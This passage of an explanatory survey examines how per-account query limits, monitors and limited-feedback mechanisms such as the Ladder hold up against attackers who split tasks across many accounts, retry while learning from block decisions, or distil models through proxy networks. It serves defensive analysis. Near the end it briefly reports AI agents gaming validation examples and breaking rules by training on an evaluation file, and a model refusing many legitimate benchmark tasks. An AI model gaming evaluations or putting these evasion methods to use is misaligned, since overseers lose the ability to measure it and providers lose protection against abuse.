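Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks with a total of 365 parts and generated 11,393 benign requests for the same parts. Stopping every attack would mean refusing 1,998 of the benign requests, or 17.5 percent. A provider willing to refuse at most 1 percent of them could stop fewer than 6 percent of the attacks.

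This calculation assumes that honest requests, like the attacker's, come from accounts the service has never seen before. If honest users instead return through accounts the service recognises, the defender can refuse the first request from any new account for one chosen part of each task. Honest users are refused once and recognised from then on, while the attacker's new account never gets that part. In the tests, this defence stopped every attack that made only one attempt and refused about 0.8 percent of honest requests.

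Real traffic probably lies in between. Sun and colleagues assigned honest requests to accounts at random in many ways. With 1 percent of honest requests refused, the attacker's median success rate was 80 percent, and most rates fell between 36 and 91 percent.

### Retries and feedback

The favourable result no longer holds when the attacker can try again after a refusal. This table shows the attacker's lowest possible success rate when the defender may refuse 1 percent of honest requests. The figures for new accounts follow from Sun and colleagues' formula for retries.

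| Attempts allowed for each part | Honest users have recognisable accounts | Honest users have new accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 97.1% |
| 16 | 92.1% | 99.6% |

Part of this increase arises because the formula counts each refusal separately. Honest users also try again after a refusal, so blocking one of them 16 times adds 16 wrongful refusals. If the provider instead counts the honest users whose attempts all fail, the formula no longer includes the number of attempts. A provider could reasonably prefer that measure, although it ignores the annoyance of being refused 15 times before getting an answer.

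Feedback is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on how the provider counts refusals. The attacker learns from every "allow" or "block" whether that combination of wording and account got through. Suppose the best combination passes 30 percent of the time and a task has four parts. With one attempt at each part, the attacker gets all four less than 1 percent of the time, but ten independent attempts at each raise that to 89 percent. The defender can prevent this rise only by blocking every version of at least one part, which also blocks every honest user who needs that part.

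The defender can't learn from its own decisions in the same way, because it doesn't find out whether a block stopped an attacker or an honest user.

In a separate simulation of this learning process, Sun and colleagues compared attackers in 3,072 settings. An attacker who always used the same approach had a median success rate of 47.2 percent. An attacker who used a standard method called Thompson sampling to learn from the allow-or-block decisions reached 99.4 percent. One who knew the true chances of success from the start did only slightly better, at 99.8 percent.

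Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on their tasks. One was no defence, eight were practical monitors, and one had privileged access to an exact list of what each request provides. A policy was acceptable if it refused no more than 1 percent of honest requests for the same parts and no more than 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. The best acceptable policy let 97.6 percent of attacks succeed on the main set of test tasks. On a second set, from task families new to the defences, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded with one attempt and all succeeded with two.

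The privileged policy shows most clearly what an account-based budget lacks.

| What the monitor knows | Successful attacks | Honest requests for the same parts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Exact content of requests, with one record per account | 100% | 0% |
| Exact content of requests, with one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows correspond to separate and shared totals in a differential privacy system, and they fail in the expected ways. The third row is a hypothetical monitor that no provider could build from its own logs.

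The tasks were synthetic, and nobody knows how often honest users of a real service request the same parts as an attacker. The result depends heavily on that frequency. With only one honest request for each attack request, one monitor held the attacker to 40 percent success with a single attempt, though five attempts raised this to 84 percent. The honest requests also shared an opening passage that the attack requests lacked, and several monitors detected this difference. The scores of individual monitors are therefore less reliable than the mathematical limits, which don't depend on wording.

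New accounts were free in these tests, and the most successful attackers used a separate one for every request. If each account cost $20, a task with four parts would cost $80, and each retry would add $20. That would deter some people, but charging $20 per account would add far more to the cost of an attack that needs 100,000 queries under a low per-account cap.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

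The use of many accounts is best documented in large-scale model extraction. For language models, this usually means distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most providers forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying its Claude models in this way, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average. A lifetime cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have forced the laboratories to use at least 16,000 accounts, which is fewer than they already had.

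The average number of exchanges per account differed widely between campaigns. Moonshot made more than 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic describes as hundreds of accounts, so it averaged at least 3,400 per account. A cap of 1,000 per account would have severely affected that campaign. The other two campaigns, by DeepSeek and MiniMax, must have averaged fewer than 600 per account.

The laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude to customers in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. A budget for the whole network would also have stopped the unrelated customers.

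These accounts could be linked, so they did not meet Sun and colleagues' strict assumption of unlinkability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers. Anthropic also caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Still, the connections became clear only after the laboratories had collected millions of answers. An attacker can also avoid such traces by paying for separate cards and network connections, so this kind of detection works partly by making each account more expensive.

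By the summer, the campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity up to August, has a chapter on distillation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges per day, or roughly 850 each. That daily average is more than the average account in the February cases made in total, but it would still have been within a daily cap of 1,000.

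Some of the data never passed through an account that the copying laboratory controlled. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that laboratories bought transcripts from proxy operators, who had secretly saved their customers' conversations. Other laboratories secretly rerouted their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers. In both cases, the queries come from people asking genuine questions. Even a perfect count of queries per person would look normal, because the answers are pooled after they leave the service.

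The US government makes similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in a memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies describe requests that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They also describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so an account may represent many people, or only part of one person's use.

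The agencies recommend improving detection, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the advisory as AA26-251A, dated 8 September.

Extra accounts give someone copying a model more queries, but not more good prompts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) therefore describes an attacker by a query budget, a data budget (the number of different prompts available) and the features of the interface. Rate limits and monitoring restrict only the query budget. The Hacker News reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude. They may have done this because good prompts are hard to produce in large numbers.

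Libon and colleagues also tested antidistillation sampling, which alters answers by shifting the model's choice of words towards ones that make the answers less useful for training. They used only the original evaluation's 5,231 mathematics problems and sent each one once. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers before training made the copy significantly more accurate than the original evaluation had reported. The attacker needed no extra queries, so a tighter budget would not have helped.

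In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. After a 90 percent reduction, a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still collect about 15 million, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined, while a 99 percent reduction would leave it with about 1.5 million.

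### What an account costs

A provider who can't link accounts to one another can try to make each one expensive. The simplest way is to charge for it, but the attacker's total cost depends on how the provider charges. Here is what an attacker would pay for 100,000 queries under four pricing schemes.

| Pricing | Through one account | Through 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per query | $1,000 | $1,000 |
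| First 1,000 queries free, then 1 cent each | $990 | $0 |
| 1 cent per query, plus $20 to open an account | $1,020 | $3,000 |
| $20 subscription with a cap of 1,000 queries | Impossible | $2,000 |

Of these pricing schemes, only a uniform price per query costs an attacker the same regardless of how many accounts they use. Free allowances make it cheaper to split the work across accounts. A fee for opening each account makes splitting more expensive, but without a cap on queries per account, an attacker has no reason to split the work.

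These are list prices, and an attacker may pay less. According to The Hacker News, the proxy services used fake or stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Someone else pays the fee when the card is stolen, and a stolen key gives the attacker access to an account that a legitimate company has opened, verified and paid for.

A deposit that the provider keeps if it bans the account could separate attackers from honest users better than a fee. Suppose the deposit is $50, and the provider bans 60 percent of attackers' accounts and 0.1 percent of honest ones. An attacker with 100 accounts would lose $3,000 on average, while an honest user with one account would lose 5 cents. This advantage depends entirely on the difference between the two ban rates. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, most monitors refused attack requests only slightly more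 often than honest requests for the same parts, and no monitor that kept within the limits on wrongful refusals reliably refused attack requests more often. If the provider based bans on refusals like these, honest users would lose their deposits almost as often as attackers.

Identity checks make accounts harder to obtain, and they don't depend on analysing queries. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. If every account required a different real person, an attacker who wanted 24,000 accounts would have to find 24,000 people willing to lend their names, which is much harder than inventing 24,000 identities. However, a check made when an account opens can't prevent a verified customer from later reselling access or losing a key. The NSA, CISA and the FBI therefore advise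 providers to watch what accounts do afterwards, for example whether a new one immediately uses its maximum allowance or a single subscription produces the traffic of a large company.

Estimates of what attacks cost usually leave out the cost of accounts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of defeating the safeguards of four leading models in July. The team looked for methods that worked on more than 75 percent of test requests in at least one dangerous subject. Finding one cost about $58 on average for one model and $278 for another. They found none for the other two models, and calculated that an attacker using the same approach would have to spend at least $14,200.

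The last figure is a statistical bound that rises with the number of failed attempts, so it partly reflects how long Timm and colleagues searched. They also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which are the attacks that an optimization signal helps. Their figures include only query charges. Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries at half a cent each, or $50. If the provider closes an account after every 50 queries and a new one costs $10, the attacker pays another $2,000 for accounts. Attacking a provider that reliably bans attackers could therefore cost far more than the published figure.

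Attackers also pay less for queries as AI becomes cheaper. If the price of using a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year, 100,000 queries that cost $1,000 today would cost $100 in a year and $10 in two years. The newest models may not get cheaper at this rate, because they are also more capable. But on older models, the price of queries would deter attackers less each year.

Cheaper computing may also weaken caps if providers respond by allowing more queries per account. Raising the cap from 1,000 queries to 10,000 reduces the number of accounts needed for 100,000 queries from 100 to ten. The cost of a verified identity or a deposit doesn't depend on the price of computing, so cheaper computing should weaken these measures less.

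### Budgets for groups of similar queries

A provider can also group similar queries from all accounts and set a budget for each group. An attacker who sends 100,000 versions of one cat photograph through 100 accounts would then draw on a single budget. If that budget were 1,000 answers, the attack would stop after one percent of its queries, and more accounts would not help.

Popular inputs would be a problem for a query budget shared by similar pictures, because thousands of people may upload the same news photograph on the same day. A leakage budget handles this better, because the service can give everyone a stored answer, which reveals nothing new, and deduct from the group's budget only when it computes a new one. This works only if the service groups pictures correctly, and near-duplicate detectors have confused signs showing different speed limits.

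Shared limits also let one user harm others. A malicious user could exhaust the budget for a common type of query, so that the service refuses such queries from everyone else. The same can happen to analysts who share one privacy budget. The provider could reserve part of each group's budget for established accounts, but then the attacker has a reason to acquire those accounts.

How well group limits work depends on the attack. They suit a search around one input, where the attacker has to send many similar queries. They help less against distillation, because a copier benefits from asking a wide range of questions, although the campaigns Anthropic described did include tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts. If an attacker splits a task into a few ordinary requests, a group limit would have to be so low that it also affected honest users, much as the shared record caused 22.3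 percent of their requests to be refused.

A group limit also covers only the queries sent to one provider. An attacker who can use answers from any capable model can split the queries among several companies, each of which sees only its share. If the companies exchanged information, as the US agencies recommend, a shared budget could cover several of them, but they would have to agree on which queries count as similar and reveal something about their customers to one another.

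## Where has limited feedback worked?

Limits on feedback have their best record in machine learning competitions, where thousands of people query the same hidden labels. The organiser publishes a test set of examples, such as photographs, but keeps the correct labels secret. Participants submit predictions, receive a score from a server, adjust their models and submit again. Kaggle is the best-known host of such competitions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) lists three open-source platforms, CodaLab, Codabench and EvalAI, that work the same way and let organisers cap the number of submissions.

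Participants can exploit the hidden labels without meaning to. Suppose someone submits predictions from 100 variants of a model on 10,000 hidden examples, and each variant's true accuracy is 80 percent. Chance typically moves each score by about 0.4 percentage points, so if the variants make independent errors, the luckiest will score about 81 percent. A participant who builds on that variant overfits to the test set and mistakes luck for progress. This harms honest participants too, because they want to know how well their model will do on new data.

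### When questions depend on earlier answers

Researchers in adaptive data analysis study how many questions can be answered correctly from one sample when each question may depend on earlier answers. A statistical query, the standard type of question, is a request for the population average of a quantity between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy is one such average. The system answering the queries has only n random examples from the population, and its answer counts as correct if it is close to the population average.

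If the analyst fixes all k questions in advance, the system can simply report the averages in its sample. The chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most

2k · e^(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 examples, an analyst could ask a million questions with about a 3 percent chance that at least one answer is off by more than 3 percentage points. The permitted number of questions grows exponentially with the number of examples.

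Adaptive questions can make the same method fail after about n queries, according to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack recovers nearly the whole sample with a number of queries proportional to n. The analyst can then ask what share of the population belongs to the recovered set. The sample average is close to 1, but the true answer for a large population is almost 0. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a milder failure. On a leaderboard with 1,000 hidden labels, the scores of about 1,000 random guesses were enough to build a submission that scored 80 percent without any knowledge of the subject.

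Adding independent noise to each answer raises the limit to about n² queries. If the answers satisfy differential privacy, the analyst's next question can hardly depend on any single example, so the sample remains representative for that question. The noise therefore helps honest analysts, who care about the population rather than the sample. The alternative is to use fresh examples for every question. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) states that this takes about k/α² examples for k questions with a permitted error of α, and calls it a central question whether about √k/α + 1/α² could be enough. For a million questions and an error of 0.01, these formulas give 10 billion and 110,000 examples, leaving out logarithmic factors.

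In general, no fast method can accurately answer far more than n² queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) first proved a limit of about n³ queries, and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered it to about n². Both proofs construct an analyst who uses the system's answers to identify the n examples in the sample, then asks a question for which the sample is unrepresentative. The analyst needs roughly n² queries to identify each example in the first proof, but only about n² to identify all of them in the second.

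The proofs assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The analyst uses encryption to hide how the questions apply to people outside the sample. Each record must also have enough attributes that the number of possible records grows faster than any fixed power of n. With fewer attributes, a large sample would resemble the population so closely that the system could use it to answer every question. If the number of attributes is about n², the limit holds even for a system with unlimited computing power. The analyst in these proofs already knows the true population and so has no honest reason to ask. The results therefore describe what an attacker could do, and provide little evidence about how often ordinary research goes wrong.

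*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proved that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic system fail after about n queries. This rules out plain rounding as a general solution.

### A budget that only overfitting uses up

A system can handle far more than n² questions if most of its answers contain almost nothing new. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose such a system, called Thresholdout. The analyst can inspect a training set freely, but only the program can see a second set, the holdout. For each query, the program compares the averages in the two sets:

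- If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway.
- If they differ by more, the analyst has overfitted to the training set. The program returns the holdout average with added noise and deducts one unit from a budget.

The number of queries can then be exponential in n, as long as the number that overfit stays below about n².

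Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout, which limits feedback from the holdout set, on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples. They chose the labels by coin toss, so no model could truly be more than 50 percent accurate. Their simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets. On the ordinary holdout, the resulting model appeared to be over 63 percent accurate. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second test, in which 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout.

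The experiment used a smaller threshold and less noise than the proof requires. For 10,000 queries, a budget of 10, answers within 5 points and a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem requires about 84 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend its constants for direct use.

### The Ladder, line by line

A competition can release even less. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it clearly beats the participant's previous best. The algorithm uses error rates, so lower is better, and a step size η:

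1. Before the first submission, set the record R to infinity.
2. Compute the new submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If it is lower than R by more than η, replace R with this error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, leave R unchanged.
5. Display R.

Here is a run of six submissions with a step size of 0.01.

| Submission | True error rate on the hidden labels | Needed for a new record | Displayed |
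|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.312 | Anything | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.306 | Below 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.324 | Below 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.287 | Below 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.281 | Below 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.264 | Below 0.28 | 0.26 |

The second submission was slightly better than the first and the third was worse, but the participant sees 0.31 each time. Rounding alone, as statistical offices use it, would have shown 0.32 for the third. With rounding alone, an attacker can also return to the same rounding edge repeatedly. On the Ladder, one account can cross each edge only once, because crossing it lowers the record.

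### Why silence leaks so little

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so with a step size of 0.01 the record can fall only about 100 times. To reconstruct everything a participant saw, we only need to know when the record changed and what the new values were. Blum and Hardt show that for k submissions this takes at most

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η)

bits. The table compares this with a leaderboard that reports every score to two decimals.

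| Submissions | Maximum with every score shown | Maximum with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,658 bits | 1,898 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 6,658,000 bits | 2,915 bits |

If everything the participant sees fits into B bits, a given strategy can lead to at most about 2^B different submissions. The formula for questions fixed in advance then covers all of them at once. The resulting error is of the order of √(log(kn)/(ηn)), which shrinks as η grows, while the rounding adds an error of about η. The two are equal when η³ is about log(kn)/n, so the total error is of the order of

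(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

With 10,000 hidden labels, the error bound for the limited-feedback leaderboard is 0.12 after 1,000 submissions and 0.13 after a million, ignoring constants. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker who makes k submissions against n hidden labels can push the error up to the order of √(k/n), which is 0.32 after 1,000 submissions.

The bound is much more useful for predicting how the error grows than for guaranteeing a useful ranking. An error of 0.12 is 12 percentage points, while leading teams often differ by less than one point. Reducing the error to a tenth of its size would take about 1,000 times as many labels. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), which is about 0.03 in this example. Since that is lower than 0.12, a better method may exist.

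The Ladder is deterministic but tolerates far more than n² submissions. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, which apply to mechanisms that must answer every question correctly. The Ladder only has to report the best result so far, and a participant whose submission fails doesn't learn by how much.

### Tests on competition data

Blum and Hardt tested a version that chooses its own step size, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition to predict photo quality. The rankings hardly changed. In the top ten, the fifth to seventh entries traded places on the public leaderboard, and the sixth and eighth swapped on the final ranking. These differences were too small to matter, since only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the first.

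The test shows that the Ladder can rank real entries properly. It does not show how people behave when they receive less feedback, because the teams had prepared these submissions while looking at Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred. In a separate simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, an attack inflated the score strongly on the ordinary leaderboard but only slightly on the Ladder.

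Zheng found a weakness in the version without a fixed step size. Its margin depends on how much two submissions differ, so a submission that changes only a couple of labels faces almost no margin. Zheng therefore recommends a fixed step size and shows that rounding the best score so far makes the separate margin unnecessary.

Small test sets are a problem for any version. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) simulated a medical competition with about 40 hidden cases and no cap on submissions. An attacker who saw only when the record changed could reduce the reported error to about 0.4 with some 10,000 submissions, although the true error stayed close to 1. The paper proposes adding randomness to the score the Ladder releases.

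### One participant with many accounts

The Ladder keeps a separate record for each account. Someone with M accounts can therefore trigger up to M times as many releases, and Zheng proves that the error bound becomes

(M · log(k)/n)^(1/3).

The number of hidden labels needed for a given error thus grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, if one account requires 1,000 labels for an error of 0.1, 100 accounts require 100,000. This is only an upper bound, but extra accounts can weaken the protection. Someone who uses a new account for every submission always sees the actual score, so the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard with rounded scores.

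Unlinkable accounts thus weaken the Ladder much as they weaken query budgets. Blum and Hardt suggest an alternative that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard, regardless of who holds it. The total leakage then depends on the number of places, not accounts. This approach works because all participants are trying to improve the same score, but users of a general AI service are not.

### Little overfitting in real competitions

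*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. This larger study did not support the claim, made in 2014 in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, that Kaggle's competitions are clear evidence that people overfit to test sets. Kaggle divides its hidden examples into a public part, which determines the scores during the competition, and a private part, which it uses only for the final ranking. A model that has overfitted should do worse on the private part.

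Most models did about equally well on the public and private examples. One speech recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, which in the theoretical worst case could have made the public scores meaningless. Yet the top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private examples than on the public ones. In another large competition, the leading entries scored about one percentage point lower on the private examples.

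The exceptions mostly had small test sets or a flawed division into public and private parts. One public test set had only 90 examples, and another competition drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. They also found irregularities in many competitions using more sensitive statistical tests, but the effects were usually too small to change the conclusions.

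Blum and Hardt's explanation is that participants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their old one behave as if the Ladder were in place, even when they can see every score. Kaggle also limited how often people could submit, so the study doesn't show that unlimited feedback is harmless. The ranking of ImageNet models also stayed remarkably consistent when researchers collected new test photographs years later, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025).

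Automated participants may be less restrained. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes stress tests in which AI research agents could see results for individual validation examples and were told to maximise their score aggressively. They found strategies that worked only on those examples. Testing on hidden labels doesn't catch every kind of cheating. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), some coding agents broke the rules by training on a labelled evaluation file. The additional data improved their models, which scored between 0.79 and 0.83 on a separate hidden test, compared with 0.77 for the best run that followed the rules.

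### Audits that answer too precisely

A statistical office faces the same problem when it checks synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate a confidential file. To decide whether the synthetic data are good enough to release, the office can train one model on them and another on real records, then compare the two models on a protected audit sample. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) studies what happens if an analyst repeatedly queries that sample. The analyst knows which n people are in it but not their yes-or-no labels, and each answer is an average over the sample.

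| Precision of each answer | Queries needed to recover every label |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.55n to 0.6n |
| Rounded to steps of 0.1/√n | 0.55n to 0.6n |
| Rounded to steps of 0.3/√n | 0.7n |
| Rounded to steps of 1/√n | Recovery almost always failed, up to 1.2n |
| Noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.3/√n | Recovery almost always failed, up to 1.2n |

With 400 people, about 240 exact answers reveal everyone's label, but rounding the answers to steps of 0.05 prevents this. An analyst who knows the labels can submit a lookup table of the right answers, which will pass the audit but be useless for anyone outside the sample.

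The figures fit Dinur and Nissim's limit of about √n, since an error of 0.3/√n in an average is an error of 0.3√n in a total. They do not show that the last two rows are safe, because the tests counted only complete recovery and stopped at 1.2n queries.

Opoku and Banahene recommend treating an audit sample as used up after about n/2 exact answers to adaptive queries. Their own method avoids adaptive queries by having the office fix the candidates, analyses and pass marks before anyone opens the sample. The required sample size therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

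### Which AI services could use this

The Ladder works because honest competitors mainly need to know whether they have improved. They can do without the exact scores of failed attempts, which an attacker needs. Honest users of some AI interfaces can likewise do without the exact feedback that an attacker needs.

An evaluation server that tests new models on a private benchmark is the closest match. A developer who wants to know whether version 12 beats version 11 loses little if the server reports only clear improvements. Hidden graders, which score an AI agent's work with secret tests, can follow the same rule. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies a language model that repeatedly submits programs to such a grader, and measures the leakage by the total number of bits in the feedback, much as Blum and Hardt do. A fine-tuning service could likewise report the loss on a hidden validation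 set only when it reaches a new low.

The rule works less well for graders whose users need to learn from failure. A programmer wants to know which test failed, and an agent in training learns little from a long series of identical answers. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) extends the Ladder to benchmarks that return more than a single score. The extended version still limits how often it releases new information. When there are too many possible ways to set a record, however, a standard method that adds noise to its answers works better.

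The Ladder relies on repeating the previous best score, and chat has no equivalent. A user who asks for a translation and then for advice on a contract needs two different answers. An image classifier has the same problem, because each honest user wants the label of their own photograph.

Even where a service could apply it, the rule would give less protection against an attacker searching for one input that works. Suppose the cat photograph has a score of 0.90, the attacker needs 0.50, and the service reports only improvements of 0.10. If one random change in 1,000 produces such an improvement at each stage, the attacker needs about 4,000 tries to make all four. Without any feedback, the attacker would have to guess all four at once, which takes about a trillion tries. Reporting which four of the 4,000 tries were improvements can reveal about 43 bits, slightly more than the 40 bits needed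 to pick one possibility out of a trillion. In a competition, a leak of 43 bits would barely affect a test set with 10,000 labels. The organizers can also check the winner on private examples, while a service has no second test after it misclassifies a picture.

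## What do honest users lose?

Competitors can do without the exact scores of failed attempts, but many other users depend on the details that the controls remove. Developers use scores to find unreliable answers, and they repeat queries to test their software. Auditors want more detail than ordinary customers do.

### Scores as a warning of errors

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they make false statements in fluent prose. Log-probabilities help detect these errors, because a model that is guessing often spreads its probability over several tokens. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka and Garnier, 2025) detects likely hallucinations from a single answer, using about ten log-probabilities per token. *HALT* (2026) uses the top 20 and looks for sudden changes in certainty during the answer.

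These methods stop working when a provider hides the numbers. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) notes that its error check can't run on models that don't provide them. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) had to reach Google's Gemini through a second Google service because the model's native interface did not return log-probabilities. Even when the numbers are available, a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) therefore treats them as one sign of uncertainty and calibrates them on test runs, so that answers reported at 90 percent are correct closer to nine times in ten.

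A developer without log-probabilities can still estimate them, usually by generating many answers and counting how often each one appears, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which studies how to protect exercises against AI cheating, uses 30 calls per question. With 30 calls, the estimated frequency of an answer has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points would take 625 calls. Hiding log-probabilities leads honest developers to send many identical queries, which a similarity check may wrongly flag as an attack.

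### Repeated queries and large volumes

Customers also repeat queries to check whether a provider has changed the model they pay for. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (model interfaces) every hour for more than four months, and asked for one token and its log-probabilities. The log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so Chauvin and colleagues averaged them, which reduces the noise for honest users just as it does for an attacker.

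In tests on open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that read only the text. On the commercial endpoints, it found 37 suspected changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. Of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23 percent returned the log-probabilities that the method needs.

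Most of the controls in earlier sections would interfere with this work. Rounding could hide a small change in the model. A service that stores and repeats its answers would keep returning the old numbers after the model had changed. A query cap would also interfere, because the project collected more than 1.7 million responses from ten providers, an average of about 170,000 per provider. Under a cap of 1,000 queries per account, the researchers would have needed about 170 accounts with each provider, and their traffic would have looked much like a distillation campaign.

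### What auditors need

Outside auditors have mostly had black-box access, meaning they can only send queries and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess where the failures are and can easily miss a backdoor. They also can't examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

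Casper and colleagues also list which techniques each kind of access allows. Queries alone are enough to run test sets and attacks prepared on a surrogate model. Some more efficient tests need probabilities, and a search for dormant dangerous abilities may need permission to fine-tune the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a milder view, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and noting that deeper access carries greater risks.

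Query limits weaken even black-box audits. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model gives a certain harmful answer less than once in 1,000 tries, an auditor needs about 3,000 queries with no such answer. With a cap of 1,000 queries, the auditor can only rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that rate limits may prevent statistically significant results. They recommend log-probabilities for more accurate estimates, but acknowledge that an evaluator could use them to work out a model's internal dimensions, as Carlini and colleagues did.

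Safeguards can also distort public tests, so that the scores partly measure the safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in one benchmark, and another evaluator reported that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Companies can give chosen auditors separate access to their models. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Such access helps auditors more than it helps the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment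 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can see the conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

### Ten thousand false alarms

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a service has 10 million honest sessions and 1,000 attacks in a month, each from a different user. Its detector catches 95 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest sessions, the false-alarm rate that Chen and colleagues chose for their detector. The detector would flag 950 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so only 8.7 percent of the flagged users would be attackers.

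In general, if a share b of all sessions are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

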